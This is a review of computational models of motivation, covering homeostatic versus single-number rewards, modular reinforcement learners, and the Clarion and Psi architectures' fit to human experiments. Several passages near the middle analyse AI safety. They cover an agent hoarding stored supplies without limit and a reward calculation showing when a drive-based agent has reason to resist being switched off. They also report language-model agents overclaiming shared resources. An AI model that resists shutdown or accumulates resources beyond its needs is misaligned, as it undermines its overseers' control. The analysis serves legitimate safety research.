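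Vamplew and colleagues point out that one number also cannot represent a strict order of priority, in which no gain in one objective can make up for any loss in a more important one. Such an order violates the continuity axiom. If a hot dinner is worth 1, going hungry 0 and a fire −10,000, an agent with a single reward will cook as long as the chance of a fire is below 1 in 10,001, whereas an agent that puts safety strictly first will refuse to cook however small the chance. Animals routinely take small risks to eat, so a very large weight on safety is probably a better model of them than a strict order.

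Completeness is harder to defend. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that an agent cannot compare. Someone who cannot choose between seeing a friend and finishing a painting may not be indifferent. If they were, adding a biscuit to the visit would decide the matter, and often it does not. Adding hunger or loneliness to the state does not solve this problem. Drive-based architectures have the same problem, because Clarion's vote and Psi's formula for motive strength also give every option a number.

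Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find more broadly that a single Markov reward cannot express most multi-objective tasks, most tasks that depend on risk, or most "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as tidying the house while always keeping a way out. "Most" here refers to all mathematically possible tasks, so the result doesn't show how often an agent with ordinary needs would meet one of these. Extra state can help with some of these tasks. In an example of Bowling's, an agent that dislikes variation receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. It should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if it remembers the first reward.

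### The case against a single number

In "Reward is enough", Silver and his co-authors suggested that one reward could represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that fixed weights exclude some good compromises. For example, an agent might have to choose between an evening with 10 units of food and no company, one with 10 units of company and no food, and one with 4 units of each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and the better of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no fixed weights can select the compromise.

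This is a good argument against fixed weights, but a single reward can be defined without them. If both set points are 10 and the agent starts from zero, the squared deficits sum to 100 after either extreme and to 36 + 36 = 72 after the compromise. An agent rewarded for reducing this sum chooses the compromise.

The same reply applies to much of their evidence from the brain. The value that certain brain regions assign to food rises with hunger, and the value of drink rises with thirst, so Vamplew and colleagues conclude that any common currency must have changing exchange rates. Keramati and Gutkin's single reward already has them. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no chemical in the brain could plausibly be an overall reward signal. Dopamine, the usual candidate, responds to unexpected rewards rather than to all rewards. This may be true of animals, but an artificial agent need not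 work the same way.

They also argue that pain and hunger cannot share a reward because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. As stated, this is too strong, because a burn does more damage per second than a missed lunch and a single reward can penalise it more. The difficulty comes when drives discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that values both work and play. Each step of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each step of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

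| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the values in the table are the same, so the agent plays again and ends up following the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that when objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov reward based on the original state can both combine them and keep the agent to its plans.

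The repair adds only one number per objective, a weight that the agent multiplies by that objective's discount factor after each step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent works. But the agent also stays bound by its first day's preferences forever, so Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade. If all the drives share one discount factor, as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, no repair is needed.

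Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument about what happens when the weights of the drives change. Suppose dinner with a friend earns a reward of 3, of which 1 is for food and 2 for company, and the designer later halves the weight of company. An agent that recorded the two parts separately can immediately calculate that the dinner is now worth 2, but one that recorded only the total has to learn the value again. Adding the agent's drive levels to its state helps with changes it has already experienced, such as getting hungry, but not with a change in the weights. A single reward can therefore limit what an agent learns even if that reward expresses the agent's preferences perfectly.

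### One network or four

Clarion keeps its drives separate when it chooses a goal but usually combines them into one reward for learning. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether it is better to keep drives separate during learning too.

Their agent lives on a grid with four resources that never run out, each concentrated in a different corner. Its internal level of each resource starts at 0.5, falls by 0.004 per step and has a set point of 5. The agent sees its own levels and the resources in the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, and it moves one square at a time. It has a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

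One version of the agent uses a single deep Q-network, whose reward is the fall in a drive that combines all four deficits. The modular version has four smaller networks. Each receives the full input but is rewarded only for its own level. The agent adds up the four networks' values for each move and normally takes the move with the highest total. Both versions have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network, so this setting, if anything, favoured that version.

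They measured the levels' average distance from their set points during the second half of the agent's life. They also varied the length of the initial period of random exploration, from one step to 10,000. The single network did better with more exploration. The modular agent did about equally well with any amount, and with only one step it matched or beat the best single networks. It also reached stable levels sooner.

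In another test, Dulberg and colleagues ran 50 agents of each kind and fixed one of the levels at 20 halfway through each agent's life, higher than either kind had encountered before. The single-network agents lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agents kept them steady.

Some of this difference may come from the reward formula rather than the number of networks. The single network's reward used Keramati and Gutkin's drive with exponents of 4 and 2, in which one large deficit reduces the reward for satisfying every other need. For example, while one level is at 20, which is 15 above its set point, cutting another deficit from 3 to 2 gives the single network a reward of only 0.14. The separate network for that need gets 5, because its reward ignores the other needs. A fairer test would have given the single network the sum of the four separate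 rewards.

Dulberg and colleagues propose that competition between needs replaces random exploration. When hunger prevails, the agent goes to the food corner, and the network for water learns about a place it would not have sent the agent to. Later thirst prevails and the agent goes somewhere else. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a single network also learns from every trip, and its preferences shift as the deficits change. The follow-up paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in various environments and adds that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew. It attributes this partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representations.

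### What it costs to add up the values

Separate learners still have to share one body. Suppose an agent has one coin and can spend it on a meal, spend it on a bus ride to see a friend, or wait. The meal and the bus ride are each worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Value to the food learner | Value to the company learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a meal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take the bus | 0 | 10 | 10 |
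| Wait one step | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Ordinary Q-learning calculates each learner's values as if the agent will next take the action that learner rates highest. Both learners therefore rate waiting at 9, as if each will get the coin on the next step, though only one can. The agent waits, faces the same totals again, and never spends the coin. An agent with one network and one reward would rate waiting at 9 and buy something.

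The designer can prevent this by updating each learner from the action that the agent actually takes next. Each then learns that waiting leads only to more waiting. But its estimates now depend on the other learners' behaviour, so the learners are no longer fully separate. In Dulberg and colleagues' experiment, the agent could always return to a corner and find as much there as before, so it never faced this kind of choice. Dulberg and colleagues recognise that coordination is a problem, and suggest that another learner could adjust each drive's weight.

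Adding up values also requires a common scale. If the food network's values were ten times larger than the others, hunger would nearly always determine the action. Separate learners still require a comparison between drives, but it happens only when the agent acts, much as in Tyrrell's free-flow hierarchy.

### Does a satisfied agent stop?

Silver and his co-authors imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn to use vehicles, quarry rock, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare the agent to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips.

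An agent that needs 20 pebbles would have no use for a company that could bring it more, since a 21st pebble would move it away from its set point. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* recommends homeostatic goals partly to make AI systems safer, an idea its author first published in 2017. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, add that too much of a homeostatic quantity harms the objective the agent was pursuing, as when a person overeats.

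This restraint comes from the shape of the reward, not the number of drives. Keramati and Gutkin's single reward penalises overeating, while an agent with seventeen drives could still be insatiable if its drive for power had no upper limit.

Even a need with a set point can lead to unlimited activity, because the agent has to satisfy it tomorrow as well as today. An agent may store food before an expected shortage, just as Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents warmed up before an expected chill. Suppose the shops may close, and each day without food carries a penalty of 9. The tenth tin in the agent's cupboard is useful only if the shops stay shut for at least ten days. The agent keeps adding tins as long as the penalty the next one prevents, on average, is greater than the effort of storing it.

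| Chance that the shops close for at least n days | Tins stored if each costs 0.1 | Tins stored if each costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves with each day: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 6 | 13 |
| Falls slowly: 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | about 90 | about 9,000 |

The agent never eats more than it needs, but its cupboard may have to hold 9,000 tins. It might also lock the cupboard or take tins from its housemates. The designer may not foresee the agent's method, just as Shkolnikov did not foresee that simulated bodies would stay near food by pushing backwards. The resources needed to store tins and the agent's beliefs about the shops limit the hoard here, but a capable agent might find a way to store tins using very few resources.

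Vamplew and colleagues mention proposals that agents should settle for a good enough result, which was also one of Simon's ways to end a goal. If the agent stopped once its chance of running out fell below 1%, it would store 6 tins in the first case and 99 in the second, however little they cost. Unlike the agent's set point for food, a rule like this limits the agent's means, here the number of tins it stores.

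A need also affects whether an agent has a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reducing its drive, the drive is the deficit squared, and rewards stop when the agent is off. A full agent can expect to become hungry by one unit and then eat, which earns −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9. Being switched off earns 0, so the agent slightly prefers that. If its food deficit is 3, three bites in a row would earn 8.51, so it has a reason to resist until it has eaten. An agent that earns 1 for every meal, whether hungry or not, always loses reward by being switched off. But if designers added a separate penalty for death to keep the drive-based agent away from cliffs, it would have a reason to resist even when well fed.

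### Language models with one need and with two

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models show restraint when they read about needs with set points. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024 that are now much weaker than newer ones. At each step, the model read its internal level and chose how many units to consume. A random change then moved the level up or down. The model earned 1 for each unit it consumed, but lost 10 for each unit of deviation whenever the level was more than 10 away from its target. Each model did ten runs of every task, with 100 steps per run. The prompt included the full history of levels, choices and rewards.

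With one need, both models mostly kept the level close to its target. With two independent needs, both models sometimes drove one of the levels far above its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for such patterns by reading the logs and do not report overall failure rates. Some runs went well from start to finish, and many others went well for tens of steps first. These figures come from the worst run they show in detail, with GPT-4o mini:

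| Step | Units consumed for need B | Need B, above target | Need A, above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 5 | 33 | 3 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 | 6 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 | 2 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | −6 |

At step 99 the model earned 325 for consuming and lost 109,840 for the deviation. It could have stopped at any time, and it kept need A under control throughout.

In a related task, the models divided up to ten units per step between two stocks, and each additional unit in a stock earned less than the last. The best policy was to keep the stocks roughly equal. Both models tended to put everything into one stock. A hint that balance was beneficial reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 units in one stock and 1,105 in the other.

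Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to those of a runaway optimiser. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the models may be continuing patterns in their own earlier answers, and the logs fit this well. In the run above, the amounts for need B rise in regular steps of five. In another run, where need B was already more than 200 above its target, GPT-4o mini's choices for it were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. A model maximising consumption would not have counted down, and one returning to the target would have chosen zero. The models only read the rewards and did not learn from them as a reinforcement learner would. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on a description of a set point to restrain a language model, but it provides little evidence about agents trained on a homeostatic reward.

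*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) examined agents that each needed a limited amount of a shared resource but could request more. With GPT-4.1 Mini, and with total welfare as the agents' stated objective, the average overclaim ratio, a measure of how much agents requested beyond their needs, was 0.64 with no cap on requests. It was 0.07 with a visible cap, and zero when the agents also had a rule to request only what they needed. These comparisons were made after the fact, but they suggest that limits on requests restrained the agents more than their limited needs did.

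## How well the models match human behaviour

Pihlakas and Kuriakose could tell when a language model had failed because their prompt stated the right level for each need. Nobody has such figures for people, so the main test of a model of human motivation is whether it behaves as people do in the same situation. The builders of Clarion and Psi have made this comparison several times and often found close agreement, but they usually chose some of the models' settings knowing the human results.

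### An audience and a stereotype

Wilson, Sun and Mathews (2010), in *A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias*, simulated an experiment published by Alan Lambert and colleagues in 2003. In each of 384 trials, participants saw a Black or white face for a fifth of a second, then a gun or a tool for a tenth of a second, and had about half a second to press the correct button. Lambert's team promised some of the 127 participants that their answers would stay confidential and told the others to expect to discuss theirs with everyone in the room.

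People mistook a tool for a gun in 24% of trials after a Black face and 22% after a white one. They mistook a gun for a tool in 19% and 21%. This pattern was stronger among people who expected an audience. Lambert and colleagues explained it with two quantities. Control is the probability that a person answers from the object itself, and bias is the probability of answering "gun" when control fails:

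chance of mistaking a tool for a gun = (1 − control) × bias

Control was 0.60 in private and 0.53 before an audience, regardless of whether a Black or white face came first. Bias was 0.56 after a Black face and about 0.50 after a white one, and the audience did not significantly affect it. So the audience apparently made people rely on the stereotype more often without strengthening it.

In the Clarion version, control is the probability that the agent uses its explicit level, which contains correct rules for telling guns from tools. Otherwise a neural network answers. The probability depends on the drive for honour, meaning the wish to obey social norms, which grows with the agent's predisposition to social anxiety on a scale from 0 to 5:

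drive in private = tanh(0.12 × predisposition)

drive before an audience = tanh(0.36 × predisposition)

control = 0.58 + 0.2 × drive − 0.38 × drive²

The function tanh rises and then levels off towards 1. The last formula gives an inverted U, so a little anxiety slightly improves control and a lot harms it.

| Predisposition | Drive in private | Control in private | Drive before an audience | Control before an audience |
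|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 3.75 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

Wilson and colleagues ran 128 agents through the same trials. The agents mistook tools for guns in 25% of trials after a Black face and 22% after a white one. They mistook guns for tools in 19% of trials after a Black face and 22% after a white one. All four error rates are within about one percentage point of the human rates.

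But much of this agreement comes from settings that Wilson and colleagues based on the human results. They trained the network on examples in which a Black face appeared with a gun about 56% of the time, matching the bias that Lambert and colleagues had estimated from people's errors. They used two curves for the drive because anxious participants had less control before an audience than in private (0.51 against 0.60), while calm ones had only slightly less (0.57 against 0.60). The agents' average control was 0.60 in private and 0.53 before an audience, as in people. Once control and bias match the human values, the errors follow from the formula above, with 1 − bias in place of bias for guns.

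| Object and face | Private, Clarion | Private, formula | Audience, Clarion | Audience, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool after a Black face | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| Gun after a Black face | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.214 | 0.207 |
| Tool after a white face | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.238 | 0.235 |
| Gun after a white face | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.235 |

The formula contains no drives, yet it gives almost the same error rates. The drive adds a reason for the loss of control and links an agent's anxiety to its errors. Among anxious agents with an audience, those with more bias made clearly more stereotyped errors. Among the other agents, the relationship between bias and errors was only moderate. Lambert and colleagues had found the same pattern in people. Nobody programmed this result directly, though one would expect it when low control leaves more of the answers to the network.

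### A target that makes people worse

*The Effects of Performance Motivation*, by Brooks, Wilson and Sun, addresses the more surprising finding that a specific target can make people perform worse. In an experiment by Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman, people directed simulated air traffic in ten-minute trials. They moved each plane down through three holding levels and chose a runway that suited the plane, the wind and the weather. They earned 50 points for a landing, and lost 100 for a crash and 10 for breaking a rule. Kanfer and Ackerman told some people to do their best and others to score 2,200, which takes at least 44 landings. Even by the sixth trial, people averaged only 28 to 35 landings. Among those who had practised only the keystrokes beforehand, people given the target did worse than people told to do their best, whether their general ability was high or low.

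Brooks and colleagues suggest that a hard target makes people anxious if they doubt they can reach it, and that they then think more explicitly about each step, which interferes with the implicit learning the task needs. They simulated 20 agents in each condition. Agents with the target chose 20% of their actions with explicit rules, compared with 5% for agents without it. The target reduced the number of landings among both high-ability and low-ability agents, as it had among people.

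The agents' behaviour matches human behaviour in its general pattern, but a detailed comparison was not possible because the original data were no longer available. The agents also learned more slowly than people at first. To get roughly the right number of landings, Brooks and colleagues had to train the agents between trials on events from the previous trial, repeating each event five times on average.

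Clarion's drives play no part in this calculation. Brooks and colleagues entered the 20% and 5% directly, after trying a broad range of values, so the simulation supports a claim about explicit rules and learning but doesn't test whether a drive produces the change. In Kanfer and Ackerman's experiment, the target did not harm the performance of people who had studied the rules of the task beforehand. Simulating this condition, which Brooks and colleagues left out, would be a better test. If the agents started with those rules and kept the same two percentages, the target should not harm their performance either.

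### Psi and people on the same island

Dörner's group had people and Psi play the same games. In one, players ran a factory that had to make electricity and heat from molasses while avoiding contamination. *Comparing the behaviour of PSI with human behaviour in the BioLab game* (Bartl and Dörner, 1998) compared 19 people with 19 runs of Psi. *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities* (Elkady, 2006) reports that the two groups had similar scores and a similar share of effective actions, but that Psi could not match the most successful people. The explanation given was that people sometimes change how they think and plan, which Psi could not do because it lacked language and self-reflection.

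The other game takes place on an island like the steam engine's. A human player steers a robot, keeps it supplied with food and water, protects it from damage and collects lumps of fuel called nucleotides, whereas Psi plays as the robot itself. Detje's *PSI plays "island"* compared 29 people with 19 runs of Psi.

| Average | Psi | People |
|---|---|---|
| Places visited, out of 45 | 29.4 | 31.1 |
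| Nucleotides collected, out of 80 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Objects approached | 150 | 161 |

Psi got these similar results by playing differently from people, which a comparison of scores alone would not have shown. It moved between places much more often than people did and tried far fewer actions on the objects it found. People preferred to examine what was in front of them before looking for something new.

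Dörner and Starker, in *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, compared 20 people with 20 Psis on eight counts, such as successful moves, failed moves and breakdowns of the robot. They report a canonical correlation of 0.88. This method weights the measures on each side to make the correlation as high as possible. If they applied it to all eight counts for 20 pairs of players, even random numbers would usually give a figure above 0.8.

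Elkady tried to match both people's averages and their ways of playing. Forty people played for two hours each, and Elkady sorted them into four groups by strategy.

| Strategy | Players | Nucleotides collected | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotides first | 14 | 106 | 8.5 |
| Balance between motives | 16 | 80 | 5.2 |
| Survival first | 5 | 69 | 2.8 |
| Stereotyped play, with little learning | 5 | 45 | 7.4 |

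Elkady then adjusted Psi's settings to imitate the strategies. For example, nucleotides had a weight of 1 in agents that put them first and 0.6 in agents that put survival first. The first agents given the nucleotide strategy collected about as many nucleotides as the people they imitated (97 against 100), but broke down about twice as often (12.7 times against 6.2). Elkady cut the growth rate of hunger and thirst from 0.009 to 0.001 and let the agents play slightly longer, and their breakdowns fell to 5.2.

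The survival version collected 64 nucleotides, compared with 67 for people, but it made 603 successful moves compared with their 230. Detje had already found this restlessness. Individual players were even harder to match. One woman collected 64 nucleotides, while the Psi that imitated her collected 104. Another made 674 failed attempts to do something with an object and visited 37 places, while her imitation made 281 attempts and visited 88. Elkady concludes that Psi can simulate individual people, but that seems too strong a claim given these differences.

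The player who collected 64 nucleotides also changed her behaviour a great deal as she played. She began by trying out objects, then explored the paths, then collected nucleotides efficiently, and in the last half-hour grew bored and fed the robot when it did not need food. Elkady thinks this feeding increased her sense of competence, which is how Psi would explain the behaviour. Elkady estimated that the importance she gave to nucleotides rose from low to high over the four sessions, but simulated her with one fixed weight, in a single run.

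Elkady reports highly significant correlations between Psi and the players for every set of settings, including sets meant to imitate different strategies. The correlations are less impressive for that reason, since they evidently do not distinguish the strategies well. All players make hundreds of moves and have only a few breakdowns, so their eight counts correlate even when their strategies differ. In the group whose resources could renew themselves, the average counts of the nucleotide-first players and the stereotyped players correlate at 0.79, although the nucleotide-first players collected almost twice as many nucleotides. That is slightly higher than the correlation of 0.75 between the survival players and their Psi imitations.

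Another difference, which no setting can remove, is that Psi has its own hunger, while a human player only sees the robot's hunger on a screen and may not be hungry. Fourteen people put nucleotides ahead of the robot's needs, but this doesn't show that they would treat their own hunger the same way. The game is a better test of Psi's needs for certainty and competence, because a person who doesn't understand the island really is uncertain.

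### What a close fit can show

MicroPsi's 150 or so settings are an extreme case, but even two can be enough to match a small set of results. Clarion's basic formula for a drive is gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline. Suppose someone's wish for company measures 0.30 on a quiet evening, when stimulus × deficit is 0.1, and 0.50 on a lively one, when it is 0.4. A gain of 0.67 and a baseline of 0.23 match both measurements to two decimal places. Other values of gain and baseline would have matched almost any other pair of measurements.

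The next evening is the first test of the formula. Suppose the house is quieter but the person has seen nobody for days, so stimulus × deficit is 0.4 again. With the same gain and baseline, the formula predicts a wish for company of 0.50. If the wish turns out to be 0.80, the modeller must give up the formula or find a testable reason for the difference.

The curves in the stereotyping model use five constants (0.12, 0.36, 0.58, 0.2 and 0.38) to match four levels of control in Lambert and colleagues' data, for calm and anxious people with and without an audience. To imitate 20 individual players, Elkady gave each Psi its own values for 14 settings, to match eight counts. The length of the simulation also varied, because people played at different speeds, and a longer run gives an agent more time to collect nucleotides. Elkady also describes how Dörner imitated the reaction times of a player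 whom the experimenters had rated "very emotional", by making Psi's arousal rise more quickly. In each case the model can produce the behaviour, which is useful to know because many models could not, but this doesn't show that the same needs produced it in people.

Testing the models' predictions of new behaviour would not be difficult. Elkady could have fitted each Psi to a person's first hour on the island and predicted the second hour, including how often the person would change places. Wilson and colleagues could have kept the same curves, measured new participants' social anxiety with a questionnaire, and predicted each person's control in front of a larger or smaller audience.

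A modeller should also compare the model with one that lacks drives, to check whether the drives affect how well it matches human behaviour. Dörner and Starker made a similar comparison, but all their Psis kept their needs and only the modulators differed. They fixed arousal and resolution level at a medium value in 20 Psis and let both vary in another 20. The Psis with fixed values collected far fewer nucleotides and broke down more often. This is evidence that modulators are useful on the island, but not that people have them, because Dörner and Starker did not report whether the fixed Psis resembled people less.

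When Yan and colleagues removed the needs from their simulated city dwellers, the simulation matched the records from Beijing much less well. This is probably the best comparison of its kind. However, the records cover what people did and intended, while the motives came from the simulation itself. The result therefore supports including needs in the model but doesn't confirm how they rise and fall.

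Measuring the motives themselves would bring a model closer to what it is meant to explain. Witten/Herdecke University's *Formal modelling and empirically-informed simulation of motive dynamics* describes a model that uses such measurements, published by Stefan Westermann and colleagues in 2017. It treats each motive as a small agent that acts on its surroundings and on the person's other motives. The simulation results predicted independent measures better than the model's input measurements did. This is a demanding comparison because the simulation has to add something to what the researchers already knew about each person. The university calls the evaluation preliminary.

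A stronger test would follow people's motives over time. Researchers could ask people several times a day how hungry, lonely or bored they are and what they mean to do next. The model would have to predict later answers from earlier ones more accurately than simply guessing that people will feel as they usually do at that hour.

### One architecture for many tasks

Modellers can reasonably answer the complaint about settings by testing one architecture on many experiments. Allen Newell, who helped found the field, argued that psychologists should do this instead of building a new small model for each experiment. Fitting twenty tasks with the same assumptions is hard, even if each task may be easy to fit alone.

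Both Clarion simulations above use the same two levels and keep many minor settings at their default values, but the important numbers differ. The temperature, which controls how random the agents' choices are, was 0.4 for the stereotyping task and between 0.01 and 0.03 for air traffic. Wilson and colleagues chose the high value because people who must answer in half a second make more random errors, but they gave no rule for setting the temperature for a third task.

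The inverted U has the same problem. Strong anxiety makes agents rely less on explicit processing in the stereotyping model, but anxiety makes them rely on it more in the air traffic model. A curve that rises and then falls allows both results, so the theory needs an independent way to tell which side of the peak a person is on. With its published constants, the curve could not have covered both tasks, because it gives a control value of at least 0.40 for every drive strength from 0 to 1, and the air traffic agents needed values of 0.05 and 0.20.

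Psi has played at least two quite different games, which counts in its favour. But like Clarion's builders, Dörner's group has shared more of its model's structure than of its numbers. Neither of the Clarion simulations tests the main function of drives in that architecture, which is to compete to set a goal. One simulation has a single drive, and the other has none that the program calculates.

### Which drives belong on the list

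The fit to Lambert and colleagues' data also does not support honour over other drives. Wilson and colleagues chose honour as the drive that best described the situation, but putting affiliation or recognition into the same formula would have produced the same error rates. The choice of drives therefore rests on other evidence, and the main lists of drives have very different origins.

| List | Where it came from | Result |
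|---|---|---|
| Murray | close study of fifty young men | about twenty main needs |
| Maslow | clinical experience and earlier theories | five levels, in order |
| Reiss | statistical grouping of answers to questionnaires | sixteen desires |
| Sun | comparison of earlier lists | seventeen drives |
| Dörner | what an independent agent needs to survive | five basic needs |

Reiss's method is the most systematic, but it can find only the desires that the questionnaire asks about, and people may not know what motivates them. Sun's list has the same strengths and gaps as its sources, which Wilson and colleagues identify as Murray, Reiss, Maslow and William James. An advantage of Dörner's question is that researchers can use a simulation to help answer it, by removing a need and seeing whether the agent still copes. This tests whether a need is useful, but people may also have needs that no longer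 help them.

Some of the disagreements are about which motives to treat as basic. Dörner's list includes a need for certainty. The nearest drive on Sun's list is curiosity, which is almost the opposite, since a curious person looks for things that are not yet certain. In Psi, though, exploring is one way to become certain. Neither list includes aggression, which Sun dropped from Murray's needs.

Dörner's group has shown how aggression might appear without a drive of its own. In a simulation that Elkady describes, biting is one of several actions available to artificial mice, and they have a built-in tendency to avoid it. They still became very aggressive when food and water were scarce, because biting has a strong effect on the world and so satisfied their need for competence. This weakens the argument that a common behaviour must have its own drive, though it does not prove that human aggression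 works in the same way.

Maslow made the boldest claim, that people attend to safety once they are reasonably well fed, then to love, then to esteem, and finally to fulfilling their potential, though he allowed for exceptions. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976 and found little support for this order. In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener used surveys from 123 countries and found that people tend to have their basic needs met before the others, but that friendship and respect were linked to a better life even where basic needs were unmet. Hunger may therefore usually come first, but company may still matter to people who are hungry. Clarion and Psi can represent this by giving hunger more weight than company.
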